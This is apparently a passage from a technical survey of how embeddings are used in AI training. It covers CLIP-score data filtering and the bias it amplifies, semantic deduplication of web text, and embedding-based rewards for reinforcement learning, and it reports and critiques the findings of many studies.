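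The embedding model probably causes the language gap. CLIP learned from English captions, so an accurate caption in Thai may get a vector that has little to do with its meaning. A lower threshold for Thai would let more captions through without improving their ranking. When Hong and colleagues repeated the geographic comparison on English captions alone, the gap between Western and non-Western sites shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Hong and colleagues also apply their criticism to LAION's multilingual data, but it is weaker there because LAION used a different text encoder.

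The audit also found sexually explicit material, which Gadre and colleagues had tried to remove before any CLIP-score filtering, using a text classifier and a classifier head on CLIP's image embeddings. Among about 400,000 image-text pairs whose type of website was known, Hong and colleagues found 4,104 from sites in categories such as pornography and violence. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of them. Hong and colleagues also read the captions and judged 211 to be sexually explicit. The filter had kept 11 of those.

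The researchers estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 explicit captions would pass across all 12.8 billion pairs. The estimate is based on only 11 captions, so the true uncertainty is wider than this range. The CLIP filter removed 95% of the explicit captions, although it was not designed to, so most of the blame belongs to the earlier safety filter. The researchers did not open the images. LAION had also used CLIP embeddings to screen out illegal images, but a 2023 investigation found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and LAION withdrew the dataset that December.

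### How a small gap widens a large one

In the sample of single faces, images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Hong and colleagues use the term exclusion amplification for this effect, in which filtering makes an already scarce group scarcer by removing a larger share of its data.

The gap in pass rates is enough to produce this change. The published figures imply pass rates of about 24.8% for female-labelled images and 28.6% for male-labelled ones. If the pool has 1,000 images labelled female, it has 1,421 labelled male. The filter keeps about 248 and 406 of them, and 406 is about 64% more than 248. In general,

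ratio after = ratio before × (male pass rate / female pass rate)

or 1.421 × 1.153 = 1.639. The result depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, so a gap of a given size does more harm in a strict filter. With pass rates of 90% and 93.8%, the same 3.8 points would have raised the male lead only to 48%. The way of stating the result matters too. As a share of all the faces, images labelled female fell from 41% to 38%, which sounds much milder.

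A second method gave a smaller effect in the same direction. Hong and colleagues compared each face's CLIP embedding with those of photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race. The filter kept 608 of the 2,444 images labelled female this way and 847 of the 3,070 labelled male. Male-labelled images outnumbered female-labelled ones by 26% before filtering and 39% after.

Race did not follow the pattern. Faces labelled White made up 66.8% of the sample, but they passed less often than faces labelled Latino or Black. Faces labelled Asian passed least often. A filter therefore won't always produce exclusion amplification, so it should be checked for each group.

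### Limits of the audit

All these labels for people came from models. Rekognition makes errors, and the second method relies on CLIP, the model under audit. The two methods agreed on gender for 95.4% of the 5,514 faces that both labelled with confidence, which makes random labelling errors an unlikely explanation for the gap. But both methods recognise only two genders and infer them from appearance.

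Captions may explain part of the gap. If photographs of older women more often come from sites with careless alt-text, the filter could be right to reject those pairs, without any bias about women in CLIP. The keyword results make this more plausible, since captions that mention women passed at a high rate while images of women's faces did not. A direct test would keep the caption the same, change only the person in the picture, and check whether the score changes. Hong and colleagues leave such causal tests to later work.

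They also did not train any models on the filtered data. They rely on earlier research to argue that a lack of data makes models worse for the groups concerned.

### Why a more accurate CLIP can be a worse filter

Replacing OpenAI's CLIP with a newer, more accurate model does not necessarily improve filtering. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, filtered the same 128 million image-text pairs with many CLIP models and trained a new model on each selection. The filter's ImageNet accuracy did not correlate with that of the model trained on its selection. One filter did as well as OpenAI's although its own accuracy was about 30% lower.

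The filters' usefulness depended on how clean their training data was. The researchers trained filters on 10 million image-text pairs from Conceptual 12M, a relatively clean dataset, and gradually replaced those pairs with unfiltered ones from the web. The filters' own accuracy fell steadily, but their usefulness fell sharply as soon as a small share of unfiltered pairs entered, and from then on they were only slightly better than no filter.

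Contrastive training is a plausible explanation. It treats every pair in the training set as a match, so a model trained on mismatched pairs learns to give high scores to similar mismatches, which are the pairs a filter has to reject. Object recognition is less affected, because the correct pairs still show the model what a dog or a bridge looks like.

Fang and colleagues also trained a classifier head on frozen CLIP image embeddings to distinguish images in Conceptual 12M from ordinary web images. Models trained on the data it selected reached 21.8% on ImageNet, compared with 17.6% without filtering and 28.9% with a CLIP-score filter trained on the same clean dataset. The head takes only the image as input, so it cannot detect a bad caption.

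To build their best filter, they started from OpenAI's weights, trained the model on 357 million pairs with human-checked captions, and then tuned it on three smaller datasets, including ImageNet. The filter keeps the top 15% of DataComp's largest pool. A model trained on that selection reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points above one trained on DataComp-1B. Some of this gain comes from tuning the filter on ImageNet, which is also the benchmark. In a smaller experiment, the tuning step raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points but the average over 38 tasks by only 1.0.

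### Later audits of filtered data

Better filtering of this kind may also strengthen stereotypes. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured, for example, whether a model places young people closer than old people to pleasant words and images. The choice of training dataset predicted the results better than the model's design did. Models trained on datasets selected by a neural network, as in Fang and colleagues' method, tended to show stronger associations than those trained on datasets selected by simpler rules. The datasets also differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the difference. The tests also include harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasantness, so a higher score does not always indicate a social harm.

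Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, link training data to model behavior, which the 2024 audit did not do. They used automatic tools to find and label nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M. For more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they calculated how often the matching images show women, then compared this with the gender associations of models trained on LAION data. A linear fit predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. If a filter changes which people appear with which words, models trained on the filtered data will probably reflect the change.

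That study covers only pairs that had already passed the filter, so it cannot show how much of the imbalance the filter caused. It labelled 42% of the people as men and 35% as women, which is about 20% more men than women. The corresponding figure for the filtered DataComp faces was 64%, but the two studies used different pools and counting methods, so the figures are hard to compare.

CLIP embeddings are also used to filter images by predicted attractiveness. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a linear head on CLIP embeddings, predicts how people would rate an image's attractiveness, and it was used to select training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines about 1.2 billion images that the predictor scored at least 4.5. Only about 625,000 of them reach the common threshold of 6.5. Images were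 more likely to reach it if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

Taylor and colleagues also used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Of 2,289 images of European paintings, 483 scored 6 or more, but none of the 6,191 images of art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania did. Part of this gap may arise because the predictor scores flat pictures higher than photographs of objects. The team attributes the predictor's preferences to its labels, which came mostly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. That makes the head, which was trained on those labels, a more likely cause than the embedding, but the team did not test this by retraining the head on other people's ratings.

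### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Developers still filter training data with CLIP scores. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025), which describes an image generator, reports removing image-text pairs that a multilingual CLIP model scores below 0.20. Older filtered data also remains in use. Most community versions of CLIP train on open web datasets, most commonly LAION's, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Commercial practice is harder to establish. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI described the data for a 2024 version of Stable Diffusion only as synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data".

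Researchers have partly explained why CLIP filtering works and have proposed replacements. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that filtering with an already trained model can help when only a fraction of the pairs are good. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) describes a move from general CLIP models to specialised filters like Fang and colleagues'. An alternative in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025), which estimates how informative each caption is, did not outperform the plain CLIP score. *InfCLIP* (2026) reported in November that most methods for valuing image and text data still relied on the CLIP score, and proposed estimating each pair's effect on training instead.

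A larger change is to replace CLIP with a language model that can read images. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that data chosen this way clearly improved a model's ability to match images with captions, but helped less with classifying images. The researchers suspect their filter selects for fluent, readable captions. If so, it may have the same bias toward polished writing that the Warsaw audit found in text filters.

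Researchers mostly compare these methods by their average score on DataComp's 38 tasks, which does not show whose images a filter removed. The benchmark's data is also disappearing, because DataComp distributes links to images rather than the images themselves. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), in which a model repeatedly filters its own training data, reports that its researchers could download only 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the smallest pool, the one Hong and colleagues audited.

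## Removing near-duplicate documents by meaning

Web crawls contain many repeated pages. A quality filter can't remove just the extra copies, because it gives every copy of a page the same score. Developers therefore remove duplicates in a separate step, which saves computing time and makes a model less likely to memorise repeated text. Most pipelines find duplicates by comparing wording, but semantic deduplication uses embeddings instead.

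### What word matching catches

The simplest method computes a hash, a short code derived from a document's exact characters, and keeps one document per code. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from the Chinese company Meituan. This step reduced its 184.9 billion crawled pages to 41.4 billion. But changing a single character changes the hash, so near-copies remain.

N-gram methods catch many near-copies. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a program can compare the sets of n-grams in two documents, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

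J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of n-grams they share, divided by the number that appear in either one. Suppose two 500-word copies of an article about a bridge differ only in one year, which one copy gets wrong. Each copy has 498 three-word runs, and three of those contain the year. If no run repeats, the copies share 495 runs out of 501, a similarity of about 0.99, and any ordinary threshold would mark them as duplicates. Deduplication can therefore keep the wrong copy and discard the correct one even when it uses no embedding model. MinHash, the standard algorithm for estimating this similarity, compares short signatures of the documents and needs little enough computation to run on billions of pages.

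*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that removing long repeated passages lowered a larger model's perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost 3 points, although the model trained on less text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Semantic deduplication is meant to catch the near-duplicates that this method misses, such as paraphrases and pages that fill the same template with different words.

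### How SemDeDup works

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. It has four steps.

1. A trained model turns each item into a vector. The researchers used CLIP for images. For text, they took the last-layer vector of a document's final token from OPT, a language model with 125 million parameters.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into k clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
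3. Within each cluster, a program computes the cosine similarity of every pair and treats a pair as duplicates if the score is above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the developer sets.
4. From each group of duplicates, the program keeps the item least similar to the cluster's centre and deletes the others.

Clustering makes the comparison feasible. A collection of n documents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 million documents have about 5 × 10¹⁵. If k-means divides them into 50,000 equal clusters of 2,000 documents, each cluster has about 2 million pairs, for a total of about 10¹¹, which is 50,000 times fewer. Real clusters are unequal, which raises the total, and the program never compares duplicates that land in different clusters. This seems to matter little, since the ImageNet accuracy of the resulting models stayed between 66.6% and 67.1% when Abbas and colleagues varied the number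 of clusters between 10,000 and 70,000.

The threshold, ε, is a weaker part of the design. Abbas and colleagues chose it to reach a target dataset size, rather than by checking which pairs were true duplicates. They tried values on a tenth of the clusters and picked the one that would produce that size. If a developer asks for half the data, this procedure will therefore remove the other half whether or not it is redundant.

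For images, half of the data was close to redundant. A CLIP model trained on 50% of a 440-million-image set from LAION reached 68.3% on ImageNet, compared with 68.7% for one trained on all of it. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. The method ignored captions, so when it merged two copies of a photograph, it discarded one of the captions regardless of its content.

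The gains on text were smaller. Abbas and colleagues used C4, a web dataset whose builders had already removed repeated three-sentence passages. A small language model trained on 80% of C4, chosen by SemDeDup, matched the perplexity of one trained on the 96% that an n-gram method had kept. When trained for longer on the reduced data, models reached the perplexity of training on the full dataset with 10–15% less computation. As a method spreads, people can overlook such differences between images and text. NVIDIA includes SemDeDup in its standard software for preparing text, and says in an older documentation page, *Semantic Deduplication*, that it can remove "up to 50% of the data with minimal performance loss", a result that Abbas and colleagues obtained on images.

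### D4, and why DCLM did without

In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) noticed that duplicates distort the clusters. For example, thousands of nearly identical shoe advertisements can form their own cluster. D4 therefore runs SemDeDup first, keeping 75% of the documents, and then clusters those documents again. To make the dataset more varied, it discards the documents closest to the new centres, which are the most typical. Leaving out the second clustering made the results clearly worse.

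In the largest test, the team trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, using D4 to select a quarter of the available documents. The model needed about 20% fewer training steps to reach the same perplexity as one trained on randomly chosen documents, and its final average accuracy over 16 tasks was about 2% higher. After subtracting the GPU time needed to compute the embeddings, the team estimated that D4 saved 3,412 GPU hours. In a smaller experiment, training twice on 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 gave better perplexity than training once on 40 billion random tokens.

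But D4 made models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Tirumala and colleagues found that the affected pages were close to the training data and easy to predict, and that perplexity on web text was a poor predictor of task accuracy. They may be right that this loss doesn't harm general ability, but it shows that removing typical text changes what a model predicts well, even when average scores rise.

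In 2024, DCLM tested SemDeDup as one of several ways to improve its dataset. It embedded about 100 million documents with BGE-base, a small embedding model, sorted them into 11,000 clusters and discarded 25% of the data. A model of about 1 billion parameters trained on the result scored 27.1 on a set of 22 tasks, compared with 27.5 without this step, and 13.8 on a broader set of 53 tasks, compared with 14.6. With the fastText filter that DCLM adopted, the scores were 30.2 and 15.4. Embedding the full pool of 200 billion documents would also have cost far too much, so DCLM kept to methods that match wording.

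A drop of 0.4 points could be chance, since the team had little opportunity to repeat its training runs. The result is better evidence that the method had no clear benefit than that it did harm. The team suspected that the choice of embedding model mattered a great deal but left this for later work.

Semantic deduplication is still used. NVIDIA's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports removing about 30% of its video training data this way. In *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon (2025) used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to deduplicate web pages about manufacturing, removing any page within a distance of 0.15 of another. Together with MinHash, this deleted about 80% of the pages and cut training time by a third, with slightly better results. The comparison was with data that had gone through neither step, so it doesn't show how much the embeddings contributed.

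### How often a close match is a false one

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of errors. In CuraWeb, MinHash reduced the 23.3 billion documents left after quality filtering to 7.97 billion, and semantic deduplication then reduced those to 6.42 billion. To choose an embedding model, the team had GPT-4o label pairs of documents whose cosine similarity was between 0.90 and 1. One candidate, jina-v3, was too sensitive to how documents began, and over 40% of its high-scoring matches were false. The team chose EmbeddingGemma-300m, whose scores matched GPT-4o's labels most closely.

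Even that model made many errors. For each band, the table shows the share of matches that were false when a single match decides, the share that were false under the team's own method, and the points that method assigns to a match.

| Cosine similarity | False matches, single match decides | False matches, soft vote | Points per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% | 8 |
| 0.98–0.99 | 34.8% | 21.9% | 7 |
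| 0.96–0.98 | 42.2% | 23.1% | 6 |
| 0.95–0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% | 5 |
| 0.94–0.95 | 65.8% | 35.5% | 4 |
| 0.92–0.94 | 71.6% | 34.5% | 3 |
| 0.90–0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% | 2 |

A pipeline with a hard cut-off at 0.95, which Li and colleagues say is a common choice, would be wrong about at least a third of the matches in every band it acts on. Raising the cut-off would not fix this, because the error rate is still 37.5% in the highest band. Some pairs of different documents have almost the same vector, so the embedding causes some of the errors. These rates depend on GPT-4o's labels of which documents are duplicates, though, and Li and colleagues do not report checking those labels against human judgements.

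The team replaced the hard cut-off with what they call soft deduplication. Each document in turn adds points to the similar documents in its cluster, and a document is removed once it has 10 points. A single match adds at most 8 points, so it cannot remove a document by itself, but a strict cut-off still applies to very close matches within each processing batch. The team made the change mainly because technical documents share so much vocabulary that they score as similar even when their content differs.

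The soft vote lowers the error rate in every band. Li and colleagues argue that false matches become exponentially less likely to add up to 10 points as more confirmations are needed, which holds if the errors are independent. But an embedding that barely reflects the tax rate on a page will probably produce the same false match with every other page built on that template. Five matches in the lowest band are enough to remove a document, although 85% of single matches in that band are false.

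The subject mix suggests that the vote did not protect technical text as intended. Documents on science, technology, engineering and mathematics made up 25.1% of CuraWeb before semantic deduplication and 19.5% after it. If those shares hold for the whole collection, this step removed about 37% of the technical documents and only 13% of the rest. Many of the removed technical documents may have been true duplicates. Later steps that favour informative pages raised the technical share to 33.6%, but they could not restore documents that had already been removed. Li and colleagues report that models trained without semantic deduplication did worse on benchmarks, so the step probably removed more useless text than useful text overall.

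### Duplicates for which purpose?

Removing near-duplicates is difficult partly because what counts as a duplicate depends on what the model is meant to learn. Li and colleagues regard tax calculators for different places as equivalent because they share a structure. The pages are nearly equivalent for teaching a model to write English, but not for teaching it tax rates, where only the few words that differ matter. Abbas and colleagues similarly found that even strict thresholds caught templated pages in C4 that differed only in a place or a name.

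Stronger models may benefit less from documents that repeat the same meaning. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 documents with those of altered versions, such as translations into Chinese. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it would adjust the model's parameters. In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were no more alike than those of unrelated texts. In stronger models they were more similar, so the translation added less to what the model learned from the original.

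The experiment supports removing paraphrases and translations, but it did not test documents that disagree. One of its supposedly harmless alterations deleted each word with 5% probability, which would sometimes remove a "not". The team also trained models of up to 344 million parameters on repeated data and found that repetition harmed the larger ones more, but it used exact copies as a stand-in for semantic duplicates.

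Kazdan and colleagues also embedded 192 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. The similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour rose predictably as samples grew to about a million documents, then much faster beyond 10 million. A developer who tests a similarity threshold on a small random sample will therefore underestimate how much that threshold removes from the full collection.

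### Effects on the trained model

*FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured how deduplication changes a model's behaviour towards different groups of people. It compared a CLIP model trained on the 375 million image-text pairs still available from LAION-400M with one trained on the half that SemDeDup kept. General accuracy hardly changed. Across 52 categories of people, mostly occupations, the average gap in recognition between masculine-looking and feminine-looking people grew from 10.4 to 11.3 percentage points with deduplication, and the largest gap grew from 30.3 to 34.6. Results for skin tone were mixed, and gaps between age groups shrank. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

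The rule for choosing which copy to keep explains part of this. For a third model, Slyman and colleagues also removed half the training pairs, but from each group of duplicates they kept the image that best matched the kind of person least represented so far. The largest gender gap fell to 29.8 points. Abbas and colleagues had found that the choice of copy made almost no difference to ImageNet accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to change the rule.

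These results concern images. In their text experiments, Abbas, Tirumala, Li and their colleagues measured perplexity, benchmark scores or the mix of subjects, none of which would show the loss of a dissenting page. Deduplication plausibly removes such pages, because embeddings often place opposite statements close together, but these studies did not count them. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system for checking factual claims, removes any training claim with a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more to an earlier one. A threshold this loose could easily remove "The bridge opened in 1952" because of its similarity to "The bridge opened in 1932", and a fact-checking system needs examples of both.

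Deduplication can also help a minority view. Suppose a false claim appears on 1,000 copied pages and a correction on one. If the program groups the correction separately, it keeps one page of each, making them equally common. If all 1,001 pages fall into one group, SemDeDup may well keep the correction, because it keeps the item furthest from the centre. A pipeline that keeps the first page it finds would almost certainly discard the correction.

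The risk of losing pages in a minority dialect depends on the embedding model. A model that ignores dialect would place a page in African American English next to a standard English page on the same topic, and the program might delete either. The program would keep both if the model separated them by dialect.

Rare safety information is most at risk of being removed when it follows a common format. A collection might contain thousands of routine bridge inspection reports on a standard form and one that records a cracked cable. Their vectors would probably be very close. Under the soft vote, the unusual report could receive points from each routine one and quickly reach 10. A developer could measure this risk by adding known reports of this kind to a collection and counting how many remain after deduplication.

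## Embedding similarity as a training reward

After a language model has learned from filtered and deduplicated text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. If the task is arithmetic, the program can check the final number. A translation or an explanation is harder to check because it can be good in many ways. Another language model can grade it, but this is slow and expensive because training needs so many grades.

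Scoring answers with embeddings takes less compute. Some researchers reward an answer for its similarity to a reference answer, and others train a small reward model that takes an embedding as its input. A more recent method samples several answers to the same question and rewards those that resemble the rest. Most of the published experiments train models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well their results apply to frontier language models.

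### From reward to update

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and training compares them with one another. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the standard formula for the advantage of answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

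Dividing by s lets tiny differences in similarity influence training as much as large ones. Four answers that score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four answers that score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. An embedding model used as a reward has to rank several answers to the same question correctly, which is much harder than telling one topic from another.

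### Similarity to a reference answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used an embedding reward to teach Tibetan to Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba. They first gave the model brief supervised training, in which it learns to reproduce reference answers token by token. They then switched to GRPO. The reward came from an embedding model that they had trained on matching Chinese and Tibetan sentences and then left unchanged. If s is the cosine similarity between an answer and its reference, and τ is a threshold, the reward is

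R = 0 if s ≤ τ

R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

With a threshold of 0.6, a similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. A similarity of 0.7 gives 0.25, and anything up to 0.6 gives zero. The researchers set the threshold at roughly the quality the model had reached after the supervised stage, so that differences between poor answers would not affect training. They added a second reward for staying in one language.

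On translation between Tibetan and Chinese, embedding similarity rose from 0.56 after the brief supervised stage to 0.72 after reinforcement learning. BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with the reference, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues then compared this model with one that had supervised training on all the data. For headlines, they measured word overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

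| Task and measure | Full supervised training | Embedding reward |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Translation: embedding similarity | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Translation: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Translation: later score on Chinese reading | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Headlines: embedding similarity | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Headlines: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 51.2% |
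| Headlines: later score on Chinese reading | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Supervised training produced better translations than training with the embedding reward. The supervised model even scored higher on embedding similarity, the measure the other model was trained to increase. The embedding reward worked better for headlines, where many different answers can be good. After translation training, the model trained with the embedding reward also kept more of its Chinese reading ability than the supervised model did.

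Zhang and colleagues credit the reward for this preservation, but the supervised model also trained for three passes at a learning rate 40 times higher. They found that both methods shifted the model's predictions on Chinese passages by about the same amount on average, which is evidence against the explanation that reinforcement learning simply changed the model less. Training with a word-overlap reward and testing on Chinese reading would show more directly whether the embedding matters. They did train with BLEU, a word-overlap reward, but they compared the results on embedding similarity, which obviously favors the embedding reward (0.72 against 0.64 for BLEU).

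A different difficulty arises when all the answers have a similar format and subject. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance exams. They found that any two explanations tended to have a high cosine similarity, whether or not they matched. They therefore subtracted a baseline:

R = 4 × [cos(a, r) − cos(a, m)]

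In this formula, a is the embedding of the model's explanation, r is that of a tutor's explanation, and m is the average embedding of random texts from the dataset. Suppose one explanation has a similarity of 0.90 to the tutor's and 0.70 to the average, while a vaguer one has 0.85 and 0.80. Their similarities to the tutor's explanation differ by only 0.05, but their rewards are 0.8 and 0.2.

This baseline depends on the explanation, so it penalises text that could accompany almost any question. A constant baseline would have no effect in GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average reward. The factor of 4 spreads the rewards over a range of about 0 to 1, which matters because the researchers add them to three other rewards, including one for a correct final answer. Checking the answer separately is sensible because embedding models often place contradictory statements close together.

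Pappone and colleagues had three language models, but no people, compare the resulting explanations in pairs, and converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The model trained with the embedding reward was rated 1554, compared with 1507 for one trained with ROUGE-L, 1481 for one trained with a language-model judge and 1467 for the starting model. Its 47-point lead over the ROUGE-L model corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. A model trained with both the embedding reward and ROUGE-L was rated 1542. Despite the differences in ratings, accuracy on reasoning questions was almost identical, at 58.1% with the embedding reward and 58.0% with either alternative.

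Both of these methods need reference answers from people. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, took them from a stronger language model instead. GPT-4o mini, the "parent", answers each prompt once. The reward for GPT-2, a much smaller "child", is the cosine similarity between its answer and the parent's, raised to a power that favours very close matches. Negative similarities count as zero. With a power of 4, similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 give rewards of 0.66 and 0.24.

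Plashchinsky tried this on five short tasks. The child's rewards rose on all of them, while a baseline that rewarded only correct answers stayed near zero. This shows that partial credit provides a training signal when correct answers are rare. But the paper reports reward curves, not the share of correct answers, and doesn't compare the embedding reward with word overlap or a language-model judge. On a task that asked for the opposite of a word, the average reward reached 0.7 to 0.8. Opposites often have similar embeddings, so much of that reward may have come from wrong answers. The child can also learn the parent's mistakes, because the reward treats the parent's answer as correct.

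### Reward models that take embeddings as input

Developers can train a model to predict how good an answer is instead of using cosine similarity directly. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model trained for this purpose on about 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5. Its encoder reads the reference and the new answer together and produces one pooled vector for the pair, which a linear head turns into a score between 0 and 1. The encoder can therefore compare details of the two texts before pooling discards information, whereas cosine similarity compares two vectors that an encoder produced separately.

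Li and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model with four different rewards. One was BERTScore, which uses embeddings of individual tokens instead of a pooled vector. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, averages those similarities, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two averages. Another was GRM-LLaMA-3B, a much larger reward model that reads text directly. GPT-4 and four of the paper's authors, who did not know which model had written each answer, rated the results from 1 to 5.

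| Reward | Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |

PrefBERT did well with both kinds of judge, while the ordinary similarity scores helped little or not at all. The human ratings cover only 150 prompts and contain an error, since PrefBERT's overall share of 51.0% is lower than its share on each of the three datasets that make up the total (60%, 55% and 55%). If the per-dataset figures are right, its lead is larger than the overall figure indicates.

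BERTScore is still used as a reward, for example to score open-ended answers in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026). In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model learns to reconstruct a text from another model's activations. Training it on BERTScore alone made its reconstructions preserve slightly less of the original's gist and detail. Training it on a language-model judge's scores improved both, even though BERTScore fell.

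*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues for reward models even smaller than PrefBERT. The method keeps the embeddings fixed and trains only a small model on top of them, with under 0.6 million parameters in a typical neural-network version. The embeddings come from Gemma-2B, a general language model from Google, not from a separate embedding model. With 10,000 training examples, training a decision-tree model took 8 seconds on a CPU, and training a small neural network took 28 seconds. Turning Gemma-2B itself into a reward model took 4,755 seconds (about 80 minutes) on a GPU.

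Sun and colleagues used another reward model to simulate human preference labels, with error rates from about 5% to 45%. The small models matched the full reward models at recognising harmless answers, but fell behind the full model built from Gemma-2B at recognising helpful ones. The Gemma-2B model gained more from additional and cleaner labels, while the small models did as well or better when labels were scarce or unreliable. One would expect this from a fixed embedding, since more labels cannot restore information that the vector lacks.

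The paper mainly argues that research is easier to check when experiments need little computing. The team trained and evaluated 12,000 reward models in about 22 hours on one server without graphics chips. They confirmed an earlier finding that averaging several reward models reduces the harm from optimising too hard against any one of them. A thorough test might use 500 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, repeated for three language models and two datasets, for a total of 6 million answers. Scoring them can take a full 2-billion-parameter reward model over 100 hours of chip time. With stored embeddings, each set of a million answers usually takes less than a minute. Researchers who cannot afford to run large models could use embeddings that others have shared.

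Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that training the whole model usually works best when there is plenty of good data, and that falling computing costs may remove the need for shortcuts. Their claim that embeddings are a by-product of writing an answer, and so need no extra computation, holds only when the same model writes and embeds the answer. They used Gemma-2B to embed answers from two other models as well, which takes an extra step. They also tested the reward models on answers that already existed, but a language model in training can produce new kinds of text that a stored test set does not contain.

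### Agreement between several answers

Models trained to reason through mathematics problems are usually rewarded for a correct final answer, which a program can check, but they can reach that answer through faulty reasoning. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined whether agreement among several solutions to the same problem could help detect this. For each of 126 problems, they compared the correct solution most like the others with the correct solution least like them. Annotators who did not know which was which found unresolved errors or inadequate support in 22% of the most similar solutions and 35% of the least similar.

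RoAR rewards agreement between a model's solutions to the same problem. The model writes six solutions to each problem, and a program scores the agreement between every pair. Half of each score comes from the cosine similarity of the solutions' all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings, and half from the words they share. A correct solution earns its average agreement with the other five, and an incorrect one earns no agreement reward. The embedding model has 22 million parameters, and the reasoning models it helps to train have 1.5 and 4 billion.

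Suppose two correct solutions have average agreement of 0.70 and 0.60. With the weights Son and colleagues chose, these solutions earn total rewards of 3.70 and 3.60, while an incorrect solution in the right format earns 1.00. Correctness matters most in this group. But if all six solutions are correct and properly formatted, GRPO subtracts the rewards they share, leaving only differences in agreement. It then divides by the standard deviation, so even small differences can have as much effect as large ones.

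The encoder may also miss much of the reasoning. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off text after 256 tokens, while the solutions in training could be up to 3,584 tokens long. If the researchers kept that default, the embedding half of the score reflects only the beginning of a long solution.

In the main experiment, RoAR raised the smaller model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 6.0 points, from 49.5% to 55.5%, but this result comes from a single training run. Over three runs with different random seeds, the average gain was 1.7 points for the smaller model and 1.4 points for the larger one. More encouragingly, on 100 problems that models trained with and without RoAR both solved, annotators found faulty or unsupported reasoning in 18% of the RoAR model's solutions and 32% of the other model's.

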